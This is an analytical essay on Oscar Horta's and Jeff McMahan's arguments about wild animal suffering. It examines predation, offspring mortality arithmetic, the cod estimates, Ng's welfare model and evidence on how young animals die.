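# Oscar Horta on early death and predation as causes of wild animal suffering

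## Wild animal suffering and McMahan's case against predation

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals that live outside human control. Humans cause some of it, but philosophers write mainly about natural causes such as hunger, disease, weather and other animals. The topic covers only sentient animals, meaning those that can have experiences that feel good or bad.

The philosophers Oscar Horta and Jeff McMahan did much to bring wild animal suffering into academic ethics. Horta, who is Spanish, argues that most suffering in nature comes from the way most animals reproduce, with huge numbers of offspring that nearly all die young. Biologists use the term r-selection for having very many offspring and investing little in each, and K-selection for having few offspring, each with a high chance of survival. McMahan, an American whose best-known books are about killing and war, held a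 chair of moral philosophy at Oxford from 2014 to 2025. He asks whether humans should end predation if they ever could. Both men reject speciesism, which means giving some beings' interests less weight because of their species, without good reason.

Philosophers first took up wild animals by discussing predators, often to ridicule animal rights. More than a century ago, the Scottish philosopher David Ritchie replied to Henry Salt's book *Animals' Rights* that if animals had rights, humans would have to protect the weak ones from the strong. He thought this absurd, and so a reason to reject animal rights. This predation argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a view by drawing an absurd consequence from it. Defenders of animals mostly tried to show that their views did not have this consequence. Peter Singer wrote in 1973 that interfering with wildlife would probably add to the suffering,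 though he would have accepted interference that could be relied on to reduce it. Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that wildlife managers should let animals be. McMahan sides with Steve Sapontzis, who accepted in 1984 that humans should prevent predation wherever doing so would not cause as much suffering as it stopped, and denied that this was absurd.

### A reason to prevent predation

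McMahan (2010) first made his case in *The Meat Eaters*, an essay published in the *New York Times* on 19 September 2010 and also on a discussion forum of the National Humanities Center in North Carolina. Most people accept that they have a moral reason not to make animals suffer, at least when they lose nothing by avoiding it. The obvious explanation is that suffering is bad for the animal. But if suffering is bad for animals when humans cause it, McMahan writes, "it is also bad for them when other animals cause it", so there is a reason to prevent it in that case too. *The Moral Problem of Predation* (McMahan 2015), a book chapter that expands the essay, uses Martha Nussbaum's illustration that a painful death is just as bad for a gazelle whether the torturer is a tiger or a human being.

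McMahan concludes only that there is a moral reason to prevent the suffering predation causes, and leaves open whether there is an obligation. Even a strong reason can be outweighed, or be impossible to act on for now. He also thinks the reason to prevent suffering is generally weaker than the reason not to cause it, so giving up factory-farmed meat comes first. In his view, an intervention is permissible only if it does not bring about something worse than it prevents. His argument does not blame wolves, which do nothing wrong because they are not moral agents.

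McMahan also limits the chapter to prey that can suffer and can have a life worth living. This excludes oysters and clams, which he regards as arguably nonsentient. The second condition is a major restriction if Horta is right that most wild animals never have such a life.

McMahan holds that predators harm their prey both by causing pain, sometimes for a quarter of an hour or more, and by taking away whatever good life the prey had left. He therefore rejects the philosopher Lori Gruen's suggestion that it might be better to work out how to make being eaten less painful. For most of the chapter, however, he argues from suffering alone, so that readers who think an early, painless death is no great harm to an animal can still accept his argument.

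Some people speculate that being eaten hurts less than it appears to, because a captured animal's brain releases large amounts of natural painkillers. McMahan reports evidence on both sides. Some soldiers noticed a grave wound only when the fighting stopped, while some people who survived a mauling remembered agony. He concludes that prey vary in how much they suffer, but that a high proportion probably suffer greatly, given the function for which pain evolved. This appeal to evolution is weaker than it seems, because pain helps an animal learn to avoid injury, and a dying animal will have no chance to use what it learns. The testimony of mauling survivors is better evidence, though it comes only from humans, and only from those who lived.

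Most people still find the conclusion preposterous, and philosophers have used that reaction as an argument. Alison Hills holds that utilitarianism, once it counts wild animals, produces duties to intervene in nature, and that this makes the theory harder to believe. McMahan answers that common opinion about animals is heavily shaped by self-interest and religious dogma, and deserves about as much trust as white Southerners' opinions on slavery before the Civil War. Yet he appeals to intuition himself when it supports his view, describing a video in which a herd of water buffalo rescues a calf from lions and noting that viewers side with the calf. If intuition is suspect about policy, it is hard to see why it should be sound about the video. This matters little, though, because the main argument doesn't depend on either intuition.

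Regan and Gruen have a more principled objection. They argue that wild animals are competent to live their own lives, and that helping them is a kind of paternalism. McMahan replies that this confuses species with individuals. Prey species survive even though individual prey often die young. In some species only about 1 percent of those born reach adulthood, which is poor evidence of competence. Though the figure is striking, McMahan uses it only to answer Regan and doesn't discuss it further.

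Another possibility is that animal suffering counts for less than human suffering. Horta addressed this in a comment on *The Meat Eaters* (2010), the version of McMahan's essay on the National Humanities Center's forum. He pointed out that nobody disputes that suffering is bad when the victims of a natural cause are human, so an opponent must defend speciesism, accept the same fate for humans, or agree with McMahan. McMahan is more cautious. He believes that persons have a higher moral status than animals because of capacities such as self-consciousness and rationality, and he allows that suffering might matter less in a being of lower status. But some human infants have a condition that will keep them permanently at the mental level of a newborn. Few people would say that such an infant's pain matters less, and if it does not, a dog's pain should not either.

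### The worth of a species

The survival of species is the value that competes most seriously with preventing suffering. McMahan deals with it briefly in his 2010 essay. He points out that biologists have no agreed criterion for telling species apart, and he saw no reason why the usual test, the ability to interbreed, should confer a special worth. If it did, donkeys would have a value that mules lack. Erler, in *Should we rid the world of carnivores if we could?*, a reply on an Oxford ethics blog, thought this too quick because the disappearance of lions or tigers would be a real loss to the planet.

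McMahan discusses this point at greater length in a 2015 chapter. He accepts that extinction generally destroys some impersonal value, meaning value that need not be good for anyone in particular, and asks how much this value weighs. He imagines a dwindling carnivorous species that no longer has an ecological role and preys only on the people of one remote region. It is hard to believe that those people ought to let it go on eating them for the sake of its impersonal value, so human suffering and death can outweigh the value of a species. Unless animal suffering counts for almost nothing, enough of it can also outweigh that value, and predators cause a great deal of it. The inference holds, but it does not establish how much suffering is enough, and McMahan admits that it is difficult even to know how one would argue about the worth of a species.

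### Two methods and the counterproductivity objection

McMahan describes two ways of reducing and perhaps eventually ending predation. Humans could gradually bring about the extinction of some or all predatory species, preferably by sterilisation. He exempts our own species, which can stop by choice. Extinction need not harm any predator, and he imagines a chemical in the food supply that makes the animals sterile and also lengthens their lives. Humans could instead introduce heritable genetic changes into carnivores so that their descendants gradually become plant-eaters, though nobody yet knows how to do this. Erler prefers the genetic method, arguing that a plant-eating animal similar to a tiger would keep most of what people value in tigers.

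Either method faces what McMahan calls the counterproductivity objection. Without predators, herbivores multiply until the land cannot feed them. Animals that predators would have killed fairly quickly then die slowly of starvation and disease, and in greater numbers. Total suffering could rise, and the average life could get shorter.

McMahan accepts this as a strong objection to almost any attempt to reduce predation now. On the forum he agreed with a scientist that eliminating predators at present would be a terrible idea. His reply concerns the future, and its first part is that ecology will advance. He recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. This example shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong in this case. Many other sceptics must have been forgotten because they were right.

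The second, more concrete part is that something other than predators can hold herbivore numbers down. Where people have driven out the predators of deer, the deer multiply and go hungry, and most communities already bring in human hunters to reduce their numbers. McMahan would replace the hunters with fertility control. When he wrote, scientists were developing sterilisation without surgery, mainly for dogs and cats, and some American communities hoped to use it on deer. He expects that humans could eventually develop a chemical method that can be given selectively and painlessly in the wild, and later perhaps regulate births by genetic means. He adds that if we would have reason to use such an ability, we already have reason to develop it sooner.

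Two people on the forum made a stronger version of the objection. One, who signed as "closetpuritan", pointed out that evolution favors whatever breeds most. If someone altered deer so that each doe had only two fawns, any doe with a mutation that escaped the limit would leave more descendants, and these would soon make up the whole population. Gerardo Camilo made a similar point about meat-eating, using the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rival can invade once a whole population follows it. He argued that universal plant-eating is not such a strategy, because a hungry herbivore that learned to eat carcasses would have abundant food and no competitors, and a new predator could evolve from there.

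McMahan (2010), in *Comments on: The Meat Eaters*, answered that a civilisation able to remove predators without disaster could also keep them from coming back, by further genetic intervention if necessary. This is a fair claim about what is possible, but it turns a single transformation of nature into the permanent management of births and genes in every ecosystem where predators used to live, whereas McMahan originally asked whether to end predation "at little cost to ourselves".

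How often herbivores would overrun their food is a separate question. David Olivier, a French writer on animal ethics, observed in the same discussion that wolves, tigers and elephants have no predators and do not multiply without limit. He is right that not every population needs a predator, but ecologists still have to look at each case.

### Tigers, wolves and moose

McMahan offers two cases in which people must decide now. The first is the Siberian tiger. Several hundred remained when he wrote, and the species had been rare for so long that its decline had presumably already caused whatever ecological disruption it would. Humans could let the tigers die out in the region or restore a large population across their former range. If both options are ecologically safe, and restoring the tigers would bring much more terror and early death to other animals, then the reason to prevent suffering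 favours letting them die out.

The argument depends on its ecological premises. The weakest is that no other predator would take over the tigers' prey, and McMahan himself acknowledges that if one did, the tigers' extinction would be a loss with no gain. The science writer Brian Switek had made a related objection to the 2010 essay, using Australian research on dingoes. Large predators can suppress smaller ones, so removing them may expose some prey to more killing. McMahan's assumption that the last tigers matter little to the region may be correct, but he gives no field evidence for it. He had also been more guarded in 2010, when he told the forum that it might be important to preserve some members of the species indefinitely.

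His second case is Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior where wolves hunt moose. By 2013 inbreeding had reduced the wolves to a few, and because the climate was warming, the ice bridges that once let new wolves cross from the mainland rarely formed. The ecologists John Vucetich, Michael Nelson and Rolf Peterson argued in the *New York Times* for bringing in new wolves, warning that otherwise the moose would strip the vegetation on which many other species depend. McMahan noticed that they appealed to the "health" of the ecosystem but never mentioned what the wolves do to the moose.

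The island is a difficult case for him, however. Pat Duffy, a biologist who commented on the 2010 essay, recalled that before wolves arrived there, the moose had eaten all the food they could reach and starved en masse in a single winter. McMahan concedes that the alternative to new wolves might be this kind of overpopulation, in which case the counterproductivity objection applies to leaving the wolves out. He suggests fertility control for the moose instead. If that worked, the only remaining advantage of wolves would be that they might cost less, and he doubts that the saving could justify inflicting violent deaths on generation after generation of moose.

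This is persuasive up to a point, but the method was not available in 2013, when the decision was open. The chapter nonetheless ends by citing the island as a place where there is already a strong moral reason to choose less predation. On McMahan's own account, the prospect of moose starving could easily have outweighed that reason.

### What McMahan concedes

Paula Casal, a philosopher who defended carnivores on the forum, asked why anyone should single them out when animals also suffer from disease, hunger, disability and fights within their own species. In the 2015 chapter, McMahan agrees that animals also die from parasites, dehydration and freezing, but writes that this only means we have reason to prevent those deaths too, when we can do so without excessive burden or neglecting other duties. His reply is consistent, but it doesn't give a reason to start with predators.

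McMahan also concedes that substantial efforts to control predation may have to wait for better science and for people who care more about animals. For now, he thinks it is more important to relieve human misery, partly because we can be more confident of succeeding. Within two weeks of publishing the essay, he allowed that he might have done better to write, "less provocatively", about reducing predation instead of eliminating predatory species.

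In *Making a Difference on Behalf of Animals Living in the Wild*, an interview with the philosopher Catia Faria (2015), McMahan said that the real reason he had turned to wild animals was "discussions with Oscar Horta". Horta had raised the issue, and an invitation to write something about animals for the North Carolina forum gave McMahan the occasion. Faria suggested that the public might more readily accept help for animals that suffer from disease, starvation, weather or parasites. McMahan agreed that this would meet fewer objections, though some people would still oppose any meddling with natural cycles, and conceded that focusing on predation was perhaps "a strategic or tactical mistake". His concession was about which problem to tackle and how to persuade people, and he did not withdraw the argument.

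Horta (2010) had already made a similar point in *McMahan on predation and intervention in nature*, a post on a utilitarian web forum. He wrote that predation should not be the main target, although discussing it helps to raise the idea of intervening in nature at all. His reason was that so many animals come into existence only to die young. He had concluded from this, on the National Humanities Center's forum, that most wild animals have more suffering than wellbeing in their lives. McMahan replied there that his own view was "closest to Oscar's", but that the questions were largely empirical and he lacked the expertise to take a position with any confidence.

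## Horta's argument from large numbers of offspring

Horta gives his grounds for that conclusion in two papers. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, argues against what he calls the idyllic view of nature, the belief that happiness outweighs suffering among wild animals. Horta (2015), in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, makes the same case with more on evolution and on competing theories of value. The central idea is older, and he credits it to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and to Brian Tomasik, who then wrote as Alan Dawrst. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

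1. People who think of wild animals usually picture large adult mammals, such as tigers, elephants and gazelles, and these are unrepresentative.
2. In a stable population, on average one offspring per parent survives to replace it.
3. Most animals belong to species whose members have very many offspring.
4. So most animals that come into existence die before maturity, many of them soon after hatching or birth.
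5. These early deaths are often painful, and they leave little time for anything good.
6. So most sentient wild animals have net-negative lives, meaning lives that contain more suffering than positive wellbeing.
7. The survivors are too few to make up for this, so suffering prevails in nature.

The remark about tigers and gazelles helps explain why the idyllic view is so common, but it isn't evidence of how animals fare. A gazelle killed in her prime may have had a good life until then, and people take her as typical. The claims about survival are close to arithmetic, but the evidence is much weaker for the claims about suffering, which depend on what a very short life is like for the animal.

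Horta responds to the sceptical objection that the whole question is pointless because nobody can know what animals feel. He answers that the objection would undermine the idyllic view as much as his own. He also thinks it goes too far, since anyone who knows how long an animal lived and what it died of can make an informed guess about how its life went.

### Why most of the young die

Suppose a population stays the same size from one generation to the next, and each pair has *n* offspring over its lifetime. On average, two of these must live to take their parents' places. If fewer did, the population would shrink, and if more did, it would grow. The share that survives to breed is therefore 2/*n*, and the share that dies first is

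1 − 2/*n*.

For a pair with four offspring, this share is one half. With 1,000 offspring it is 99.8 percent, and with 2 million it is 99.9999 percent, or all but two. Large numbers of offspring are common in nature. The bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs on average and the American lobster around 8,500, while an ocean sunfish may release 300 million at a time.

Real populations rise and fall, but this hardly affects the result. If animals with 1,000 offspring per pair doubled their numbers every generation, four of each thousand offspring would survive instead of two, and 99.6 percent would still die young. Such growth could not last long, because ten doublings would multiply the population by 1,024. The formula can also be slightly inaccurate because some animals reach maturity but never breed. If *n* is an average over breeding pairs only, the formula counts these adults among the young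 that died, though this makes no practical difference in a species that lays millions of eggs.

The more serious gap is that the formula doesn't give the age at death. An animal destroyed as an egg has felt nothing, while a young fish that lives for months may have had many good and bad experiences. Ecologists long had little data on deaths this early in life. Hill, Sleboda and Millar (2020) point out in *Youth in the study of comparative physiology* that Edward Deevey's influential summary of survival in wild populations, published seven decades earlier, lacked data on the earliest stages of life. Such data have accumulated since, but they have to be collected in the field for each species because no one can deduce them from the number of eggs.

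Horta applies this argument to nearly all invertebrates, which are by far the most numerous animals, as well as most fish and amphibians and many reptiles. The exceptions include primates, some birds such as albatrosses, and even dung beetles. His conclusion would hold for most newborn animals even if most species had few offspring, because the prolific species produce so many more individuals. A single cod that lays 2 million eggs produces as many potential offspring as 500,000 mothers with four young each.

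Horta attributes this pattern to limited resources and to natural selection, which favours whatever passes on the most genes. Having a few offspring and looking after them can succeed, but it usually takes complex behaviour and leaves a species vulnerable when its habitat changes. Far more kinds of animal can reproduce by having huge numbers of offspring. The resulting suffering is a by-product of this successful method of reproduction and has no evolutionary purpose of its own.

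### The equation, and why the argument doesn't need it

Both papers connect this reasoning to an equation that the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals, t is time, and dN/dt is how fast the population grows. The rate r is how fast it would grow per animal without crowding. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can sustain. While N is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, that term falls towards zero and growth slows to a stop.

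Horta uses both letters loosely, treating r as the number of offspring and K as a measure of how well they survive. A footnote to the 2015 paper describes K as "ultimately, the odds each new individual survives", and *Why the Situation of Animals in the Wild Should Concern Us*, a guest post Horta wrote for Animal Charity Evaluators, describes it as the number of animals that survive. But K is the largest population an environment can support. A stretch of sea might support a million cod, which is a high K, while each egg has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming an adult. Similarly, r is births minus deaths, so a species with many of both can have the same r as a species with few of either.

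The equation also doesn't show how many young die, which is what Horta wants to know. Once N equals K, growth is zero whatever the value of r, whether two young die each year or 2 trillion do. Horta doesn't need the equation, though, because the replacement arithmetic uses only a roughly stable population and the number of offspring per pair, and neither depends on what K means.

The same goes for the terms r-selection and K-selection, which biologists took from the two letters. Horta called the division a simplification in 2010, and in 2015 he added that specialists had criticised the theory behind the terms and that he assumed only the basic contrast between the two ways of reproducing. According to Rethink Priorities' *Life history classification*, the theoretical foundations have since been discredited and some large groups of species do not fit on the scale, though biologists still use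 a related classification of species as fast or slow.

By the end of 2020 Horta had given up the terms altogether. In a podcast interview with the Sentience Institute, he said he regretted using them because the wider theory had made wrong predictions about other features of animals' lives, and readers might think he endorsed it. He granted that the labels were rhetorically powerful, but said he should probably have written about the number of animals brought into existence instead. He did roughly that in *Confutando la Visione Idilliaca della Natura* (Horta 2020), an updated Italian version of the first paper, which contrasts "maximising survival" with "maximising the quantity of individuals".

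This correction changed the vocabulary but did not undermine the argument. The discredited theory tied large numbers of offspring to other traits, such as a short lifespan. A fish that lives for decades and lays millions of eggs does not fit that theory well, but nearly all of its young still die early.

### The cod of the Gulf of Maine

Most animals die young, but this alone does not show that they suffer. Horta argues that they usually starve or are killed by other animals, that such deaths are likely to be painful, and that these animals have had few or no chances of enjoyment beforehand. He then raises two objections himself. Many of these animals have very simple nervous systems and may not be sentient, and their lives are so brief that the total suffering may not be so great. He accepts that both points lower the estimate of suffering, but he thinks that so many more animals die young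 than survive that suffering still far outweighs enjoyment.

His illustration is the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. Fisheries scientists estimated the stock in 2007 at about 33,700 tons. Horta assumes an average weight of 33.7 kilograms, which he admits is too high, and so arrives at a round million fish, all of them adults. Suppose each lays 2 million eggs, one egg in ten becomes a codling (a young cod), there is a one-in-ten chance that codlings are sentient, and each suffers for just ten seconds before it dies. Then the expected suffering from one spawning is

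1,000,000 × 2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200 billion seconds,

or about 6,338 years. Over sixty years of annual spawning, it comes to some 380,000 years, for one species in one patch of sea.

These totals cover a million adult fish. Dividing 200 billion seconds by a million gives 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days of suffering per adult per spawning. Even that is too high on his own assumptions, because he counts every adult as an egg-layer. If half the fish are male, the figure drops to a little under 28 hours.

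To show that suffering prevails, Horta would also have to estimate happiness, which he doesn't do. About nine minutes of enjoyment a day per adult, as intense as the suffering of the young, would cancel the 2.3 days of suffering over a year. If males are left out of the egg count, less than five minutes a day would be enough. A second of being eaten alive may be much worse than a second of contented feeding is good, and nobody knows whether a cod has nine good minutes in a day. Still, the example shows that a great deal of suffering is likely even on cautious assumptions about sentience and duration, but not that the two objections leave the balance unchanged, as it was supposed to.

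### The revised estimate

Horta came to think that these figures were too moderate. The Italian version counts only 500,000 mothers, which corrects the mistake about males, but raises everything else. Half of the eggs now hatch, the chance that the larvae and small fish are sentient is 0.9, and each suffers for ten minutes. The sum becomes

500,000 × 2,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 600 seconds = 270 trillion seconds,

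or about 8.5 million years, 1,350 times the original result.

He also adds the comparison between suffering and enjoyment that was missing in 2010. For each year a mother lives, her young suffer for a total of 17.1 years. Since a fish can be happy for at most one year per year of life, he concludes that suffering far exceeds enjoyment, and that it would still exceed it if an egg were 17 times less likely to produce a sentient animal.

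This is a much better argument, but it leaves out the fathers. Each brood has two parents, so there are about 8.5 years of suffering for each year of adult life. If an egg were 17 times less likely to produce a sentient animal, a brood would suffer for about one year while its parents lived for two between them. Suffering would then outweigh happiness only if the adults were happy less than about half of the time, assuming the two are equally intense. That may well be true of cod, but it is a claim about the lives of adult fish, and we cannot infer it from the number of eggs.

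Most of the increase comes from the change from ten seconds to ten minutes, which multiplies the result by sixty. Horta cites studies of cod embryos and larvae to support his assumptions about development, but gives no source for how long a larva suffers. With ten seconds and his other new figures, the suffering comes to about 52 days per adult per year, and an adult that was happy for a seventh of its time would balance it. Whether the cod example proves that suffering outweighs happiness therefore depends heavily on how long a larva suffers, which no one has measured.

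### Faint and brief experiences

In the 2015 paper, Horta makes no calculation and considers the objections one at a time. He grants that many animals die before they are sentient, that others may have only faint experiences because sentience probably develops by degrees, and that some deaths are quick. He also grants that some animals die before adulthood but live long enough to enjoy themselves first. He replies that many others have developed nervous systems and die badly, and that even mild suffering counts and adds up to an enormous total across a huge number of animals.

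This argument is right about the amount of suffering, but the same reasoning applies to pleasure. If a larva's faint pain counts, so does any faint satisfaction it gets from feeding, and multiplying by a trillion increases both totals. We can conclude from the large numbers that what happens to the young matters far more than what happens to the few adults, but not whether an average short life is good or bad.

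Horta's argument relies on the thought that the lives of animals that die young contain little besides a painful death. This is most convincing for an animal that dies within minutes of becoming sentient. A hatchling that feeds for three days before a larger fish swallows it in a second is a harder case, because its death takes up a tiny part of its life, and the balance of suffering and happiness depends on what those three days were like. They may have been days of hunger and stress, which would support his argument. In the Sentience Institute interview, Horta called the assumption behind his estimate speculative and said that there was no more accurate method.

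On some moral theories, the large number of bad lives could make nature bad even if happiness outweighed suffering overall. Utilitarians add up all the good and bad experiences, so the balance matters to them. Horta points out that egalitarians object to an unequal distribution of wellbeing, and that prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, would also object to a world in which some animals enjoy life and others experience almost nothing but pain. Other theories hold that no amount of happiness can compensate for suffering. Horta has said that he is sympathetic to putting those who suffer most first, which may be why he is not more troubled by the uncertainty about the balance. He still thinks the balance is important, because if happiness prevailed, a utilitarian could defend preserving nature as it is and accept the suffering of some animals.

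### Early death as a loss

Finally, Horta argues that death itself harms these animals, apart from any pain. The ancient philosopher Epicurus denied that death could harm anyone, since the dead experience nothing. The usual reply, which McMahan accepts, is that death deprives the victim of good experiences it would otherwise have had. Some philosophers, including Ruth Cigman, restrict this harm to beings that are aware of themselves as existing over time. Horta thinks this restriction is unnecessary, because any animal that can have good experiences can lose future ones, whether or not it thinks about the future. He concludes that an early death harms every sentient animal.

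Utilitarians may object that counting death as a further harm counts the same loss twice, because the absence of later pleasures already reduces total happiness. Horta mentions this objection, but his case does not depend on answering it. He adds the harm of death only for those who accept it, and says that suffering would prevail even if that harm were not counted.

How much harm an early death adds depends on what the animal loses. If adult life is mostly good, as the Italian version allows it may be, a young cod that would otherwise have grown up loses a great deal, but hardly any would have. A larva that escaped one predator would very probably starve or meet another within days, so it loses only those few days by dying. If they would have been bad, it loses nothing. The loss looks much larger when the larva's life is compared with a full cod lifespan, but in a stable population only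 two of a pair's millions of offspring can live that long.

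## Whether reproduction or predation is the deeper cause, and whether suffering prevails

Horta's explanation of early death overlaps with McMahan's concern about predators. In the 2015 paper, Horta writes that the usual way of reproducing maximises the number of sentient beings who "starve or are eaten". Many of the early deaths in his argument are therefore killings by predators, and someone could accept all his arithmetic and still think that predation is the main problem. Whether that is right depends on what kills young animals and what would happen to them if that cause of death were removed.

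### What kills young animals

Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes research on wild animal welfare, concludes in *How wild animals die* (2025) that predation is the leading cause of death among small and juvenile land vertebrates. The main study behind this conclusion is Hill, DeVault and Belant (2019), *Cause-specific mortality of the world's terrestrial vertebrates*, which pools data from projects that put collars or tags on wild animals. According to ESF, the New York environmental college where two of the three researchers worked, the data cover 120,657 animals of 305 species, and the fates of about 42,000 of them were known. Predators caused 55 percent of the deaths and legal hunting 17 percent.

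The nonprofit's longer review, *How wild animals die* (2020), reports that predation was about twice as frequent in juveniles as in adults among mammals and reptiles. It accounted for more than 95 percent of documented deaths among juvenile reptiles. Young and adult birds died of much the same causes.

These data probably miss most of the deaths that matter to Horta. Small animals die at the highest rates and are the hardest to track, and fish and young amphibians have had little study. Most of what researchers know about insect deaths comes from agricultural pests, which often die in unexpected ways. Many of the whiteflies in one study had developmental abnormalities, such as failing to complete metamorphosis, and rain drowned many of the moths in another. Some studies have tracked young fish with radio tags, but fish that can carry a tag have already outlived nearly all their siblings.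 In one estuary cormorants ate 39 percent of the young salmon, and elsewhere cormorants and herons ate 65 percent of the young trout on their way to the Baltic.

The evidence on fish larvae is more mixed. Early mortality often exceeds 95 percent, according to *Quantitative molecular detection of larval Atlantic herring (Clupea harengus) in stomach contents*, but it is hard to tell how much of this is predation, partly because larvae are soft and translucent and soon become unrecognisable inside a predator. *Trade-offs between risks of predation and starvation in larvae* describes a simulation of bluefin tuna in which 49 percent starved, 29 percent were lost at hatching and 20 percent were eaten by predators. Deaths peaked four days after hatching, less than 48 hours after the larvae first needed to find food. These results depend on the model's assumptions about food and predators.

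Some larvae die of neither hunger nor predation. In the experiments reported in *Born small, die young*, sardine larvae lived in tanks with no predators, and 34.5 percent of the deaths came before the age of three days, when the larvae were still living on their yolk and did not need to catch food. Larvae that were small at hatching were more likely to die. Hunger and predation can also act together. *Growth, survivorship, and predator avoidance capability of larval shortnose sturgeon* points out that starvation may affect how well a larva escapes predators, so a predator may eat a larva that hunger had already weakened. Nobody knows, therefore, whether predators or hunger kill more of the most numerous young animals.

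### Immediate and underlying causes

Suppose a pair of fish has 1,000 offspring over its lifetime and the population is stable, so 998 of them die early. If predators eat 900, and hunger, disease and cold kill the other 98, then predation is the immediate cause of most of these deaths.

If the predators were removed, more young would survive at first and the population would grow, but it couldn't grow forever. Once numbers settled, only two of each pair's 1,000 offspring would survive, as before, and something else would kill the 900 that predators used to eat. If each pair had ten offspring instead, and numbers held steady, only eight would die early. The number of offspring is the underlying cause of early death, because it determines how many must die young, whatever kills them.

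Something similar happened to mule deer in Colorado when researchers removed coyotes over the winter, in a 1992 study that Wild Animal Initiative describes. Predators killed fewer deer, but no more deer survived, because more of them starved. Ecologists call this compensatory mortality, and in most cases it is probably only partial, since some of the animals that predators kill would otherwise have lived. *A framework for understanding how and why animals die*, a preprint, also separates the events that kill animals from the conditions behind them, and warns against controlling predators when the real problem is a shortage of food. However, it is about conservation, and the deeper causes it mentions are things like lost habitat, not large broods.

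The fish example can mislead, because if the pair had ten offspring and nothing else changed, still only one in 500 would survive and the population would collapse. Ten are enough only if survival rises to one in five. Having fewer siblings might raise survival that much where the young compete for food, but not where predators take a fixed share of the young regardless of their number. In that case, broods could safely shrink only if predation also fell. Predation may also partly explain why broods are large. Ng (1995), who proposed a science of animal welfare in the wild, observed that predators are hard to avoid and that many species survive by producing a great many young. Over evolutionary time, predation is therefore one cause of the large broods that Horta calls the main cause of suffering in the wild.

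How and when an animal dies also matter. A larva swallowed by a fish in a second may suffer much less than one that starves for two days, so replacing predators with hunger could make things worse even if the number of deaths stayed the same. This is the counterproductivity objection again, applied to the young. But a larva that escapes its predator and starves a month later has had another month of life, which may have been good or bad.

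The number of breeding adults can change too. A hundred pairs with 1,000 offspring each produce 99,800 early deaths per generation. If the loss of predators allowed 200 pairs to live in the same place, there would be 199,600. In an interview with the Sentience Institute, Horta gives the reverse case, in which a pair has 800,000 sentient offspring and two normally survive. If just one more dies, the next generation has half as many parents, so about 400,000 fewer young die for each original pair.

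In the standard model of competing species that Ng used, a population's final size depends on resources and starting numbers, not on how fast it can grow, so births could fall without reducing the number of adults. Ng also gave an example of a growing population in which each adult has ten offspring. Three survive with a welfare of 2 each and seven die with a welfare of −1 each, for a total of −1. If births fall to five, and two survive and three die, the total is +1. The welfare figures are invented, but the example shows how fewer births could improve the balance even though fewer offspring grow up.

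Horta is right that ending predation alone would not greatly reduce the number of early deaths. McMahan never claimed it would, and he already accepts that births would have to fall, since he proposes controlling herbivores' fertility.

### Ng's model and its correction

None of this establishes that suffering outweighs enjoyment, though Ng argued in 1995 that it probably does. He thought an animal that finds enough food and mates probably has a good life, but found it "difficult to imagine a positive welfare" for the far more numerous animals that die young, or for the many males that never mate. He supported this intuition with a model from economics.

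The model starts from the question of why animals suffer at all. They could have evolved to feel slight pleasure when starving and great pleasure when eating, which would also motivate them to eat. Ng's answer was that feelings use energy, and that each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last. Making success fairly pleasant and failure fairly unpleasant therefore takes less energy than making success ecstatic.

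Suppose that every animal either succeeds, with enjoyment E, or fails, with suffering S, and that there are n failures for each success. The enjoyment of one success costs a, and the suffering of one failure costs b. Natural selection favours the largest possible difference between success and failure, E + S, for a given total cost, a + nb. At the best point,

nE′(a) = S′(b),

where E′ and S′ are the amounts of feeling that one more unit of cost would produce. Since n animals bear the cost of suffering for each one that bears the cost of enjoyment, each failure suffers less than each success enjoys. Ng believed that the number of failures would more than make up for this, so that total suffering, nS, would exceed E. He called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

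Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the last step. If feeling increases with cost to the power of 3/4, the equation gives E = n³S. With ten failures for each success, the successful animal then enjoys 1,000 times as much as each failure suffers, so total enjoyment is 100 times total suffering. With a power of 1/2 the totals are equal, and with 1/3 suffering is about three times enjoyment. Feeling rises more and more slowly with cost in all three cases, as Ng had assumed, so that assumption doesn't determine which is greater. Suffering is greater if the square of the feeling also rises more and more slowly with cost (that is, if the square of the function is concave). Groff and Ng know of no clear evidence on whether it does.

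Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, because perception seems to work roughly that way. For example, a person who can just tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one can't tell 100 centimetres from 101. With this function, the result depends on a quantity αM, which combines the resources an animal has for producing feelings with how much feeling they produce. As n becomes very large, the average excess of suffering per animal approaches ln((αM + 1)/2). This is positive if αM is above 1 and negative if it is below 1, so they conclude that either suffering or enjoyment could prevail.

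But the result is less open than this suggests for animals with very many young. When αM is much below 1, the formula gives suffering a negative cost, which is impossible. The best feasible solution is then for the failures not to suffer at all. For our pair with 1,000 offspring, which has 499 failures for each success, enjoyment can outweigh some real suffering only if αM lies between about 0.996 and 1.021. Outside that range, either the failures don't suffer or suffering prevails. This holds only for the logarithmic function. The whole model also assumes that failures only suffer and successes only enjoy themselves, and much of the dispute is about whether they do.

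The correction did raise a possibility that Horta's argument leaves out: where failure is almost certain, each animal might suffer less, because strong suffering would use a lot of resources and change little. Groff and Ng think this is confirmed by the fact that animals with many young tend to have short lives. That is weak support, because a larva that dies on its third day has a short life whether or not its suffering evolved to be mild.

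*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, a forum essay from February 2026, gives a good reason to doubt such arguments. Sea turtles can have hundreds of young, most of which die early, but a survivor may live for 50 to 80 years and needs pain to protect its limbs. Natural selection acts through the survivors, so we have no reason to expect a hatchling to feel less when a bird eats it. Hunger wouldn't fade because it was common either, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. The essay quotes Groff himself saying that such arguments deserve "relatively low epistemic weight". The turtle example is less convincing for fish larvae, though, because their nervous systems are still developing when most of them die.

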